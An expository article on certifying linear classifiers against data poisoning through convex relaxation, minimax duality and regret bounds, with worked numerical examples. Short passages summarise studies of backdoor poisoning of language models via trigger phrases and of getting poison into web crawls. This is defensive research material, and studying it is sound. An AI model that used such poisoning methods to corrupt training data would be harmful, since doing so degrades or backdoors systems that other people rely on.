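# Certifying learners against data poisoning with convex relaxations and duality

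## What does a certificate against data poisoning promise?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the resulting model worse. Most machine-learning systems get at least some of their training data from people the developer does not know, such as customers who write product reviews, users who mark messages as spam, and anyone who posts text on the web. An attacker may need only a user account to join them. A certificate against poisoning is an upper bound on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do. It covers even the attacks within that budget that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an ordinary security test covers only those the tester tried.

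The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Today's language models are also vulnerable. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, however much clean text the models had trained on. Getting such text into the training data also looks feasible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated from simulations that comments by outsiders could survive crawling and filtering on about 0.13%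 of the pages in a large web crawl.

The theory of certificates began with much simpler models, which sort inputs into two classes.

### The game between attacker and defender

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean training points drawn independently from a distribution p*. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers describing, say, an image or an email, and y is a label, +1 or −1. The attacker looks at the clean points and adds εn points of their own. The number ε is the poisoning budget, so with 1,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker may add 30. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are which, removes those that look suspicious and trains a model on the rest. The defender tries to minimize the model's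 average loss on fresh, clean data from p*, while the attacker tries to maximize it.

This attacker knows all of the clean data and the defender's algorithm. Steinhardt and colleagues justify the assumption with the cryptographic principle that security should not rest on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume that the attacker also knows the test set. These assumptions don't weaken the guarantee, because a bound that holds against an attacker with this knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

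The attacker can add points but cannot change or delete existing ones. The reasoning in the 2017 paper is that deployed systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, while changing old records would require a break-in first. A certificate against this attacker therefore gives no protection against someone who has already got into the database.

### How the defender learns

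A linear classifier is a list θ of d weights, one for each feature. It computes the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d and predicts the sign of the result. In a spam filter the features might be word counts, with positive weights for words that are typical of spam and negative weights for words that are typical of honest mail. The natural measure of failure is the 0–1 error, the share of points on which the predicted sign differs from the label. This measure is awkward to minimise, because it stays flat as the weights change and then jumps when a point crosses the boundary. Defenders therefore train on a substitute. For the support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, the substitute is the hinge loss:

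ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

The product y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the point lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. A point with a product of 1 or more has zero hinge loss. A product of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, even though the prediction is correct, and a product of −2 gives a loss of 3. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the 0–1 error. An average hinge loss of 0.1 on test data therefore means that the model misclassifies at most 10% of that data. But the loss on a single point has no upper limit, so one point far out on the wrong side can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, which an attacker can exploit.

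The defender wants to minimise the test loss L(θ), the expected hinge loss over the distribution p*. Since p* is unknown, the defender instead minimises the average loss over the training points. This is called empirical risk minimisation, and *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) formulates both regression and classification this way. The model can overfit, meaning that it fits the training points very well but does badly on other data. To reduce overfitting, the defender usually regularises the model by penalising large weights or capping the length of θ.

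This training problem is easy because the hinge loss is convex in θ. The graph of a convex function of two weights is shaped like a bowl, so a ball released anywhere inside it rolls towards the lowest level without getting stuck in a higher hollow. Formally, the straight line between any two points of the graph never runs below the graph. The hinge loss is convex because it is the larger of two straight-line functions of θ, and sums of convex functions are convex too. A set is also called convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not in a crescent.

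### Filters and the feasible set

A defender who trains on everything is in trouble, since a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The defender therefore filters first. The feasible set F consists of all the labelled points that the filter would let through. Write D_c for the clean points and D_p for the poisoned ones. The defender then learns

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over all (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F

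The filter acts on the whole mixture, so the defender loses some honest data as well.

Two simple filters recur throughout this literature. Both use the means of the two classes, μ₊ and μ₋; below, μ_y is the mean of the class that a point claims to belong to, and μ_−y is the mean of the opposite class. The sphere filter drops points too far from their class mean in straight-line distance:

F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y}

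The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two means:

F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y}

An example shows how the two filters differ. The positive class has mean (2, 0), the negative class has mean (−2, 0), and both use r = 3.5 and s = 4. An attacker adds a point labelled +1 at (−1, 0), close to the negative mean. The point is 3 from the positive mean, so it passes the sphere filter, but its slab score is |−3 × 4| = 12, well above the threshold of 4, so the slab filter removes it. If the attacker places the point at (2, 3) instead, it is still 3 from the positive mean, but its slab score is 0 and it passes both filters. Together, the filters tightly restrict movement towards the other class but only loosely restrict movement in every other direction. Text data may have tens of thousands of these other directions, compared with one in this example.

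The defender sets the thresholds r_y and s_y to discard a chosen share of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues mention 30% as an example, while Koh and colleagues remove 5% of each class in their experiments. For each label, both filters leave a convex set of permitted inputs. The feasible set can also exclude invalid inputs. If the features are word counts, the attacker must submit non-negative whole numbers, and the permitted inputs no longer form a convex set.

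We have not yet said where the class means come from, and their origin matters. A fixed filter is one that the poisoned data cannot influence. Examples are a rule that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list, and an oracle filter, which uses the true class means of p*. No real defender knows those means, but the oracle is useful for diagnosis because if an attack succeeds even against it, defenders with less knowledge have reason to worry.

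In practice, a defender usually has to estimate the means from data that includes the poison, which makes the filter data-dependent. Koh and colleagues compute the filter's parameters from the full mixture of clean and poisoned data, discard the points that score as too anomalous, and train on the rest. A fixed filter removes every poisoned point outside F. When the filter is data-dependent, the poisoned points also shift the estimated means and therefore the feasible set, so the attacker may be able to get points through that the filter would otherwise have removed.

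### Why the worst case is hard to find

Testing a model against the known attacks leaves most possible attacks unexplored. One of the datasets in the 2017 paper contains 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, each with 784 pixels. At a budget of 3%, the attacker adds 390 images and can choose some 306,000 numbers freely within the limits of the filter. Surviving a dozen attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would survive the rest. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could evade the filters they studied, but the new attacks they designed with those filters in mind did. They warn that testing only against basic attacks can give a defender "a false sense of security".

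The alternative is to look for the worst attack directly. Written out, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(θ̂) over all sets D_p of εn points,
where θ̂ minimises the training loss on (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F

Data poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning that one player's objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem. Gambella and colleagues describe the same structure in machine teaching, where a teacher chooses the examples from which a learner will learn. The teacher's problem is the upper level, and the learner's training problem is the lower level. A poisoner has the teacher's role but chooses examples to harm the learner.

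The attacker's problem is hard because a poisoned point affects the objective only through the model that the defender learns. To evaluate a change in one point, the attacker has to work out how the trained model responds, which in the simplest approach means retraining for every candidate. Although the training loss is convex in θ, the test loss can have many local maxima as a function of the poisoned points. An attacker who improves the points step by step may therefore stop at a low maximum, which Steinhardt and colleagues suspect happened to a gradient-based attack in their experiments. A data-dependent filter makes the problem harder still, because F also changes with D_p.

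Solving the problem exactly is therefore infeasible in general. Heuristics exist, and for some convex learners one can replace the lower problem with the equations its solution must satisfy. But finding a damaging attack with a heuristic does not rule out a worse one.

### Bounds from both sides

A certificate is an upper bound B such that L(θ̂) ≤ B for every permitted D_p. One can prove such a bound without finding the worst attack. Steinhardt and colleagues do so by replacing the bilevel problem with a simpler one and swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum.

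A certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case test loss, and a concrete attack gives a lower bound. If an attack forces a test loss of 0.09 and the certificate for the same defence is 0.10, the true worst case lies between the two, and the defender knows it almost exactly. If the certificate is instead 0.60, a much better attack may exist or the bound may be loose, and the defender can't tell which from these two numbers alone. A high certificate therefore doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. So a method that produces both a bound and a nearly matching attack is more useful than one that produces only one of them.

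The 2017 certificate is approximate. It holds only if certain stated approximations do, such as treating the loss on clean training data as a stand-in for the loss on test data. Computing it also requires the clean data on its own, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for the design stage, when a developer can assess a defence on datasets known to be clean. This can give the developer some confidence in the defence, but the resulting number is not a guarantee for a system later deployed on other data.

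### Which harms the bound covers

A bound on average test loss concerns the model's overall accuracy, which not every attacker wants to reduce. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several aims. Availability attacks degrade the model more or less indiscriminately. In an early example, attackers fed spam filters "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to block legitimate messages. Targeted attacks change the predictions on a few inputs the attacker has selected. Backdoor attacks make the model misbehave on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, but behave normally otherwise.

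The 2017 certificate covers availability attacks. If it bounds the test loss at 0.05, at most 5% of test inputs are misclassified, but an attacker who wants one particular email to reach one particular inbox can succeed within that 5%. The certificate is even less suited to backdoor attacks, because inputs with the trigger hardly ever occur in clean data, so a model can have a very low average loss and still fail on every one of them. Souly and colleagues planted such a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, and a bound on average clean loss would not have ruled it out.

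Vassilev and colleagues consider availability attacks usually detectable from ordinary performance metrics, but they would rather prevent the damage during training than discover it during testing or deployment. A certificate's bound helps with prevention because it lets the developer compare defences before anyone attacks.

For targeted attacks, it is more useful to guarantee that the predicted label of a particular input would have been the same whatever the attacker did within the budget. Some defences do this by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a vote, so that each poisoned point can corrupt only a limited number of votes. This guarantee does not imply low average loss, since a prediction that no such attacker could have changed may still be wrong.

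## How does duality turn the attacker's problem into a convex one?

In the bilevel problem, the attacker maximises the test loss while the learner minimises the training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues have the attacker maximise the training loss instead. They then swap the order of the maximisation and minimisation, so that the attacker responds to the model. This leaves a convex function of θ to minimise, and its minimum is an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attack within the budget can cause.

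### From test loss to minimax loss

The derivation assumes that the filter, and hence the feasible set F, is fixed. L(θ; S) is the sum of the losses of model θ over the points in a set S, while L(θ) is still the test loss. Θ is the set of models the learner can choose from, which Steinhardt and colleagues take to be all weight vectors whose length is at most some number ρ.

Suppose that an attack D_p leads the defender to learn θ̂. Step (i) replaces the test loss of θ̂ with its average loss on the clean training points:

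L(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c)

The clean points are a random sample from p*, so the two numbers should be close if the dataset is large and the cap on θ prevents overfitting.

Step (ii) adds the loss on the poisoned points that survive the filter:

(1/n) L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

This inequality holds because no loss is negative. If 1,000 clean points have a total loss of 40 and 30 surviving poisoned points have a total loss of 15, including the poisoned points raises the value from 0.040 to 0.055. The divisor is still n even though the combined set has more than n points, so the right-hand side is slightly larger than the average loss over the mixture.

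Step (iii) replaces the real defender, who may also filter out clean data, with an imagined one who filters only the poison. θ̃ denotes the model that this imagined defender learns. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the change to matter little unless the filter is so aggressive that it removes important clean points.

Since θ̃ minimises the loss on D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F), its loss on those points is the lowest that any model in Θ can achieve. The attacker also gains nothing by placing points outside F, where the filter deletes them. Exchanging a deleted point for a surviving one adds a non-negative term to the loss of every model, so the lowest achievable loss cannot fall. It is therefore enough to consider attacks that lie entirely inside F. The whole chain is

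max over D_p of L(θ̂)

≈ (i) max over D_p of (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c)

≤ (ii) max over D_p of (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

≈ (iii) max over D_p of (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

= max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ ∈ Θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) = M

The last line defines the minimax loss M, the largest training loss on clean plus poisoned data that an attacker can force on a learner who minimises that loss. If both approximations are accurate, the worst-case test loss is at most about M.

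### One objective for both players

In the original bilevel problem, the learner's objective includes the loss on poisoned points, but the attacker's does not. In M, both objectives include it with equal weight, so the game is zero-sum.

This makes the problem much better behaved, because the attacker's objective in M depends only on the value of the learner's minimum, whereas in the bilevel problem it depends on which model attains that minimum. Suppose the learner has just two models. Model A has a clean loss of 0.02 and the poison adds 0.30, for a total of 0.32. Model B has a clean loss of 0.25 and the poison adds 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The learner picks B, so the clean loss is 0.25. Now suppose the attacker moves the poisoned points slightly and the poison adds only 0.27 to model A. Its total drops to 0.29 and the learner switches to A. The clean loss falls from 0.25 to 0.02, but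 the minimum total falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. An attacker who maximises the clean loss has to deal with many such jumps, whereas the minimum total changes gradually.

It is possible to keep the attacker's true objective, but doing so has drawbacks. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study an attacker who maximises the loss on the clean training data alone. There is no filter, and the attacker fixes the labels of the poisoned points in advance. The learner fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, with a penalty on large weights. Because of the penalty, the learner's problem has exactly one solution, and Costa and colleagues can replace the problem with an equation that sets the gradient of the training loss to zero.

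That equation multiplies the unknown poisoned features by the unknown weights, which makes the problem non-convex. After a series of exact rewritings, these products are the only non-convex part left, and a general-purpose solver can then compute upper bounds on the attacker's true objective. In experiments on eight datasets, the rewritten problem gave substantially stronger bounds than the plain version within the same time limit. But proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult, even for a linear model with no filter.

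### Letting the attacker move last

Write f(θ, D) for (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D), the loss that both players now care about. In M, the attacker commits to a set of points and the learner responds with the best model for that set. If the learner commits first and the attacker responds, the attacker does at least as well. To prove it, take any attack D and any model θ. Then

min over θ′ of f(θ′, D) ≤ f(θ, D) ≤ max over D′ of f(θ, D′)

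The minimum over all models cannot exceed the value at one of them, and the maximum over all attacks cannot be lower than the value at one of them. The left-hand side depends only on the attack D, and the right-hand side depends only on the model θ. The inequality therefore still holds if D is the attack that makes the left-hand side as large as possible and θ is the model that makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

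max over D of min over θ of f(θ, D) ≤ min over θ of max over D of f(θ, D)

The left-hand side is M. Mathematicians call this result weak duality, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of f.

Weak duality bounds M from both sides. Because M is a maximum over all attacks, the loss that remains after the learner has trained on any particular attack is at most M. For any particular model, the loss under the worst attack on that model is at least M. Neither the attack nor the model has to be optimal. A conference reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper initially doubted the lower bound because the attack their algorithm produces need not be part of an optimal pair of attack and model, but accepted after reading the reply that this isn't required.

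### The worst attack on a fixed model

The swapped problem still contains a maximum over sets of εn points. Once θ is fixed, however, the poisoned points no longer affect one another. Each one adds its own term ℓ(θ; x, y) to the total, and the attacker can maximise each term separately. The point that maximises one term maximises all of them, so the worst attack consists of εn copies of a single point. Those copies contribute εn/n = ε times the loss at that point, which gives

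U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

For the images of ones and sevens, the dual upper bound U(θ) reduces the attacker's search from about 306,000 numbers to 784 pixel values and a label. By weak duality, M ≤ U(θ) for every θ in Θ, so a defender who stops before reaching the minimum of U still has a valid bound on M, though a higher one than necessary.

For the hinge loss, finding the worst point is easy. The loss goes up as y⟨θ, x⟩ goes down, so for each of the two labels the attacker minimises a linear function of x over the permitted inputs. With only the sphere filter in place, the solution is a formula. Starting from the class mean μ_y, the attacker moves the full radius r_y in the direction that lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ fastest. The worst loss is then

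max over y of max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖₂)

Because of the term r_y‖θ‖₂, a longer weight vector gives the attacker more influence. If all the weights double, moving a poisoned point a given distance from the class mean has twice the effect. Minimising U therefore balances fitting the clean data, which usually requires large weights, against limiting the harm from the worst permitted point, which favours small ones. The slab filter adds two linear constraints for each label, and the problem becomes a small convex program that standard software can solve.

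A single location suffices here because the model doesn't change in response to the poisoned points. When the model does change, an attacker may need points in both classes. Koh and colleagues proved that two locations, one per class, are enough against an SVM or a logistic regression if the filter is fixed and the permitted inputs for each label form a convex set. If some attack makes the defender learn a model θ̂, then an attack with no more points and only two locations produces the same model. The theorem allows fractional copies, such as 12.4 points at one location and 17.6 at the other. As Costa and colleagues note, it therefore doesn't justify using two locations when the attacker must add a prescribed whole number of points to each class.

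### Why U is convex

Take two models θ₁ and θ₂ and the model halfway between them, θ_m. Because the loss is convex in θ, every point (x, y) in F satisfies

ℓ(θ_m; x, y) ≤ ½ ℓ(θ₁; x, y) + ½ ℓ(θ₂; x, y)

The first term on the right is at most half the worst loss of θ₁ over F, and the second is at most half the worst loss of θ₂. So the loss of θ_m at any point (x, y) in F, including the point that is worst for θ_m, is at most the average of the two worst losses. The same argument works for any other weighting of the two models, so the worst loss over F is a convex function of θ. Adding the clean loss, which is also convex, preserves convexity, so U is convex.

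The argument requires convexity only in θ, which the learner chooses, and not in x, which the attacker chooses. F can therefore have any shape, such as a ball or a crescent. Steinhardt and colleagues stress that it may even be a discrete set of points, as it is when the features are word counts.

A discrete F can, however, make the worst point hard to find, because minimising a linear function over whole-number inputs subject to the sphere constraint can take a great deal of computation. The defender can instead use a convex relaxation, which allows fractional word counts and so replaces F with a larger convex set. The maximum over a larger set is at least the maximum over the original one, so the relaxed version of U is still an upper bound on M. The bound may be looser, though, and its worst point might be a document with 0.4 occurrences of a word, which no attacker can submit.

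The argument also covers a learner who penalises large weights instead of capping their length. Koh and colleagues use this version, adding λ(1 + ε)/2 times the squared length of θ to the expression for U, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared length is convex, so the sum is still convex.

### When the swap loses nothing

Weak duality doesn't determine how much higher the minimum of U is than M. A small example shows how a gap can arise. Suppose there is one feature, unrelated to the label, so that half of the clean points have yx = 1 and half have yx = −1. The average clean loss is then 1 for every θ between −1 and 1. The attacker can add one point, so ε = 1/n, and its input must be x = 5 or x = −5.

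If the attacker moves first and picks a point with yx = −5, the learner sets θ = −0.2. This model has zero loss on the poisoned point and a clean loss of 1, so the total is 1. A point with yx = 5 is no better for the attacker, since the learner then picks θ = 0.2. If the learner moves first, its best choice is θ = 0, which has a loss of 1 on either poisoned point and a total loss of 1 + ε. So M = 1, while the minimum of U is 1 + ε.

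With two poisoned points the difference disappears. The attacker places one at yx = −5 and the other at yx = 5, and any change in θ that reduces the loss on one increases the loss on the other by at least as much. The lowest total is 1 + ε, whoever moves first. The attacker wants to spread the poison evenly over the two inputs, which is impossible with an odd number of points. With three, the attacker has to split them two to one and again falls short, by 1/n.

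The standard remedy in game theory is to let players randomise. John von Neumann proved that the order of play makes no difference when each player chooses probabilities over a finite number of options and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) extends this result to a much larger class of games, which includes those whose payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

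To bring poisoning into this class, let the attacker choose a probability distribution π over F instead of a list of εn points. The payoff becomes

(1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · (the average loss of θ on points drawn from π)

This payoff is linear in π, because the average loss on a blend of two distributions is the same blend of their average losses. It is convex in θ as long as the loss is. If Θ is also convex and compact (closed and bounded), like the ball of radius ρ, then swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum does not change the value, a property called strong duality. The common value is the minimum of U, since an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them.

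A real attacker has only εn points and can only approximate the best distribution, so the loss they can force may fall short of the minimum of U, as it did with one and three points. Steinhardt and colleagues use the guarantees of the online learning algorithm that minimises U to show that this shortfall vanishes for large datasets. The minimum of U is therefore close to M for a fixed filter and a convex loss.

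### A worked example with one feature

M need not be close to the actual damage, as an example small enough to solve by hand shows. The data have one feature, and the class means are +1 and −1. Every clean training and test point lies exactly at its class mean, so yx = 1 for all of them. The defender uses a sphere filter of radius 6 and picks a weight θ between −2 and 2. Steps (i) and (iii) are then exact, because the clean training loss equals the test loss and the filter removes no clean points.

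A clean point has a loss of max(0, 1 − θ). A poisoned point labelled +1 may lie anywhere from −5 to 7, and one labelled −1 anywhere from −7 to 5. In both cases yx lies between −5 and 7. For a positive θ the worst permitted point has yx = −5 and a loss of 1 + 5θ. For θ between 0 and 1, therefore,

U(θ) = (1 − θ) + ε(1 + 5θ)

As θ rises above 1, the clean loss stays at zero while the loss on the worst point keeps growing, so U increases. As θ falls below 0, both losses grow, so U is higher than at 0. The minimum must therefore lie between 0 and 1, where U is a straight line with slope 5ε − 1.

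If ε = 0.1, for instance with 10 poisoned points added to 100 clean ones, the slope is −0.5, so U is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. An attacker who places all 10 points at yx = −5 forces a training loss of exactly 0.6, because θ = 1 is also the best response to that attack. The upper and lower bounds on M are therefore equal, so the duality gap is zero. At θ = 1, the learner classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss, so the certificate of 0.6 comes entirely from the attacker's points, each of which has a loss of 6.

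No other attack with this budget does better. As long as θ is below 1, raising it by 0.1 lowers the average clean loss by 0.1 and raises the poison's contribution by at most 0.1 × 5ε, which is 0.05 when ε = 0.1. The learner therefore always lowers its total loss by increasing θ until it reaches 1. The true worst-case clean loss is zero, while the certificate is 0.6.

When ε = 0.25, the slope of U is +0.25, so the minimum is at θ = 0 and equals 1.25. The attacker now places all 25 points at yx = −4.1. As θ rises from a slightly negative value towards 1, the clean loss falls at a rate of 1, but the poisoned points' contribution grows at a rate of 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025. The learner therefore lowers θ to −1/4.1, or about −0.244, where the loss on the poisoned points reaches zero. Since θ is negative, the model misclassifies every clean point. The clean loss is about 1.244, so the certificate of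 1.25 is now almost exact.

The attacker in this case does slightly better by placing points inside the edge of the filter. Points at yx = −5 would also flip the sign of the weight, but the learner could fit them with θ = −0.2, for a clean loss of only 1.2. As yx approaches −4 from below, the forced clean loss approaches 1.25. At exactly −4, all weights from −0.25 to 1 give the same training loss, so the outcome depends on how the training algorithm breaks the tie.

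The change happens at ε = 1/5, where the strongest possible effect of the poison, 5ε, equals the effect of the clean data. This table shows the outcome on either side of that threshold, with 100 clean points:

| Poisoned points | Certificate (minimum of U) | Attack (all points at yx =) | Training loss forced | Weight learned | Clean loss | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
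| 10 | 0.60 | −5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 | 1.14 | −5 | 1.14 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 | 1.21 | −4.8 | 1.208 | −0.208 | 1.208 | 100% |
| 25 | 1.25 | −4.1 | 1.244 | −0.244 | 1.244 | 100% |

Between 19 and 21 poisoned points, the certificate rises by only 0.07, while the model goes from perfect to wrong on every point. The duality gap is close to zero in all four rows, so it can't be used to detect this change. A small gap shows only that the upper bound is close to M, which can still be far from the loss on clean data. In the first two rows, the discrepancy comes entirely from step (ii), which counts the loss on poisoned points as damage.

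Koh and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. If no model can fit both the clean and the poisoned points, and the poisoned points are few, the learner does best by fitting the clean data and accepting a high loss on the poison. An attack that maximises the combined loss can therefore be harmless, and a defender who discards points with unusually high loss will probably remove it.

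The certificate for this example is still valid at low budgets, since the true loss of zero is below 0.6, and a better filter can lower it. For any radius r above 1, the minimum of U is the smaller of εr and 1 + ε, and the threshold is ε = 1/(r − 1). Reducing the radius from 6 to 3 raises the threshold from 1/5 to 1/2. At ε = 0.25, this lowers the certificate from 1.25 to 0.75, while the worst clean loss an attacker can cause falls from about 1.25 to zero.

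## How does online learning compute the bound, and what does regret guarantee?

The best certificate is the minimum of U, and because U is convex, many standard methods could find it. Steinhardt and colleagues chose one from online learning, the study of learners that must make each decision before seeing its loss. To evaluate U, their algorithm finds the worst permitted point for its current model, and together these points form an attack. A guarantee from online learning then limits how far this attack can fall short of the certificate.

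### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm runs for T = εn rounds, one for each point in the attacker's budget. Write θ_t for the model at the start of round t. In the first model, θ_1, all the weights are zero. Each round has five steps:

1. Find the permitted point (x_t, y_t) on which θ_t has the highest loss.
2. Compute U(θ_t), the average clean loss of θ_t plus ε times its loss on that point. If this is the lowest value so far, store it as U*.
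3. Compute g_t, the gradient of the average clean loss plus ε times the gradient of the loss on the new point.
4. Move the model against g_t, keeping it inside the ball of radius ρ.
5. Add (x_t, y_t) to the candidate attack.

After the last round, the algorithm returns U* and the T points it has collected.

For the hinge loss, a point has gradient −yx if its product y⟨θ, x⟩ is below 1, and gradient zero if the product is above 1. At exactly 1 the loss has a kink, and any value between these two gradients works. When the product is below 1, a step against the gradient adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights θ, which makes the model fit that point better. In each round, the attacker looks for the point that has the highest loss under the current model, and the learner then updates the model on that point.

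In step 4, the algorithm subtracts each new gradient from a running total z. The next model is z/κ, where η is the step size and the divisor κ (λ in the paper) starts at 1/η. If z/κ would lie outside the ball, the algorithm raises κ to ‖z‖/ρ, which puts the model on the ball's surface. It never lowers κ, so later steps are smaller. With ρ = 2 and η = 0.8, for example, κ starts at 1.25 and a gradient of 1 moves the weights by 0.8. Once z has reached a length of 4, κ is 2 and the same gradient moves them by 0.5. This update is a variant of regularised dual averaging, which according to Steinhardt and colleagues often converges faster than gradient descent when the length of θ is capped.

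By weak duality, U* is a valid bound on M after any number of rounds, even if the step size is badly chosen. But this guarantee requires step 1 to find the worst point. If the search misses it, the value computed in step 2 is lower than U(θ_t) and may be lower than M.

### Ten rounds on the one-feature example

In the one-feature example, every clean point has yx = 1, the filter lets through poisoned points with yx between −5 and 7, and the weight θ lies between −2 and 2. With 100 clean points and ε = 0.1, the algorithm runs for ten rounds, and the true minimum of U is 0.6. The first five rounds, with η = 0.8, are as follows:

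| Round | Weight θ_t | Point found (yx) | U(θ_t) | U* so far | Gradient g_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.5 |

In the first three rounds, the weight rises because the clean data push it up at a rate of 1 and the poison pushes it down at a rate of only 0.5. By round 4 the weight is above 1, so the clean loss is zero and only the poison moves the weight. From then on the weight alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, and U* stays at 0.70. All ten collected points lie at yx = −5, and a learner who trains on them has a total loss of at least 0.60. M therefore lies between 0.60 and 0.70.

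A smaller step size would have given a looser bound. With η = 0.08, the weight rises by only 0.04 per round and reaches 0.36 in round 10, where U is 0.92. The bound is still correct, but it is 0.32 above the loss the attack forces.

In the first round, the weight is zero, so every permitted point has a loss of 1 and the algorithm could pick any of them. The table assumes that it picks yx = −5. If it picked yx = 7 instead, that point would not help the attacker, because the learner fits it with zero loss. The attack would then force a loss of 0.54 instead of 0.60.

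### Regret

Online learning studies a game that lasts T rounds. In round t the learner commits to a model θ_t, an opponent then reveals a loss function f_t, and the learner pays f_t(θ_t). The learner can't hope to do well in absolute terms, because the opponent may reveal functions on which every model does badly. The usual yardstick is instead the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ ∈ Θ of Σ f_t(θ)

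Both sums run over the rounds t = 1, …, T. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round tends to zero. In the long run, the learner then does about as well as someone who knew all the functions in advance but had to use one model throughout.

In the poisoning algorithm, the function for round t is

f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)

The opponent here picks the point after seeing the model, so the learner needs a guarantee that holds even then. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that gradient descent's regret bounds hold against an opponent who adapts to the learner's choices.

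In the ten rounds above, the learner's total loss is 1.1 + 0.9 + 8 × 0.7 = 7.6. The best fixed weight, 1, would have given a loss of 0.6 per round, or 6.0 in total. The regret is therefore 1.6, an average of 0.16 per round.

### Why the attack nearly matches the bound

Let A be the lowest loss that any model in Θ can achieve on the clean data and the collected attack together, divided by n as before. In the example, A is 0.60. Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper states that if the loss is convex, then

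A ≤ M ≤ U* and U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn)

The first part is weak duality, applied to the collected attack and to the model with the lowest U so far.

The second part follows from two observations. The first is that the learner pays exactly U(θ_t) in round t, because (x_t, y_t) is the worst permitted point for θ_t. Hence

(1/T) Σ f_t(θ_t) = the average of U(θ_1), …, U(θ_T) ≥ U*

since the lowest of several numbers is at most their average.

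The second observation is that averaging the T functions reproduces the training loss on the poisoned dataset. For any fixed θ, the clean loss is the same in every round, and the poison contributes ε/T times the sum of its losses. Since T = εn, the factor ε/T equals 1/n, so

(1/T) Σ f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

The minimum of the right-hand side over θ is A, so dividing the regret by T gives the average of the U(θ_t) minus A. The average of the U(θ_t) is at least U*, so the gap U* − A is at most the average regret. In the example, the gap is 0.10 and the average regret is 0.16.

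The points in the attack are the worst responses to θ_1, …, θ_T, and U* must be the minimum over those same models. The algorithm uses the right models, but the published proposition takes the minimum over models that come one round later. This leaves out the starting model and includes a final one on which the algorithm never evaluates U.

Proposition 1 is a special case of a general result for zero-sum games. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves that the duality gap between the two players' average choices is at most the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds. An attacker who picks the worst point in every round has no regret, because no fixed point could have done more total damage, so only the learner's regret remains in the bound. The theorem also suggests improving the algorithm slightly by evaluating U at the average of the models as well.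 In the example, the average weight is 0.84, where U is 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 the algorithm reports.

### How the attack finds its own mixture

With ε = 0.25, the algorithm has to choose more than one distinct point. It starts at θ = 0, where U has its minimum of 1.25, so U* is optimal from the first round. Building the attack, however, takes all 25 rounds.

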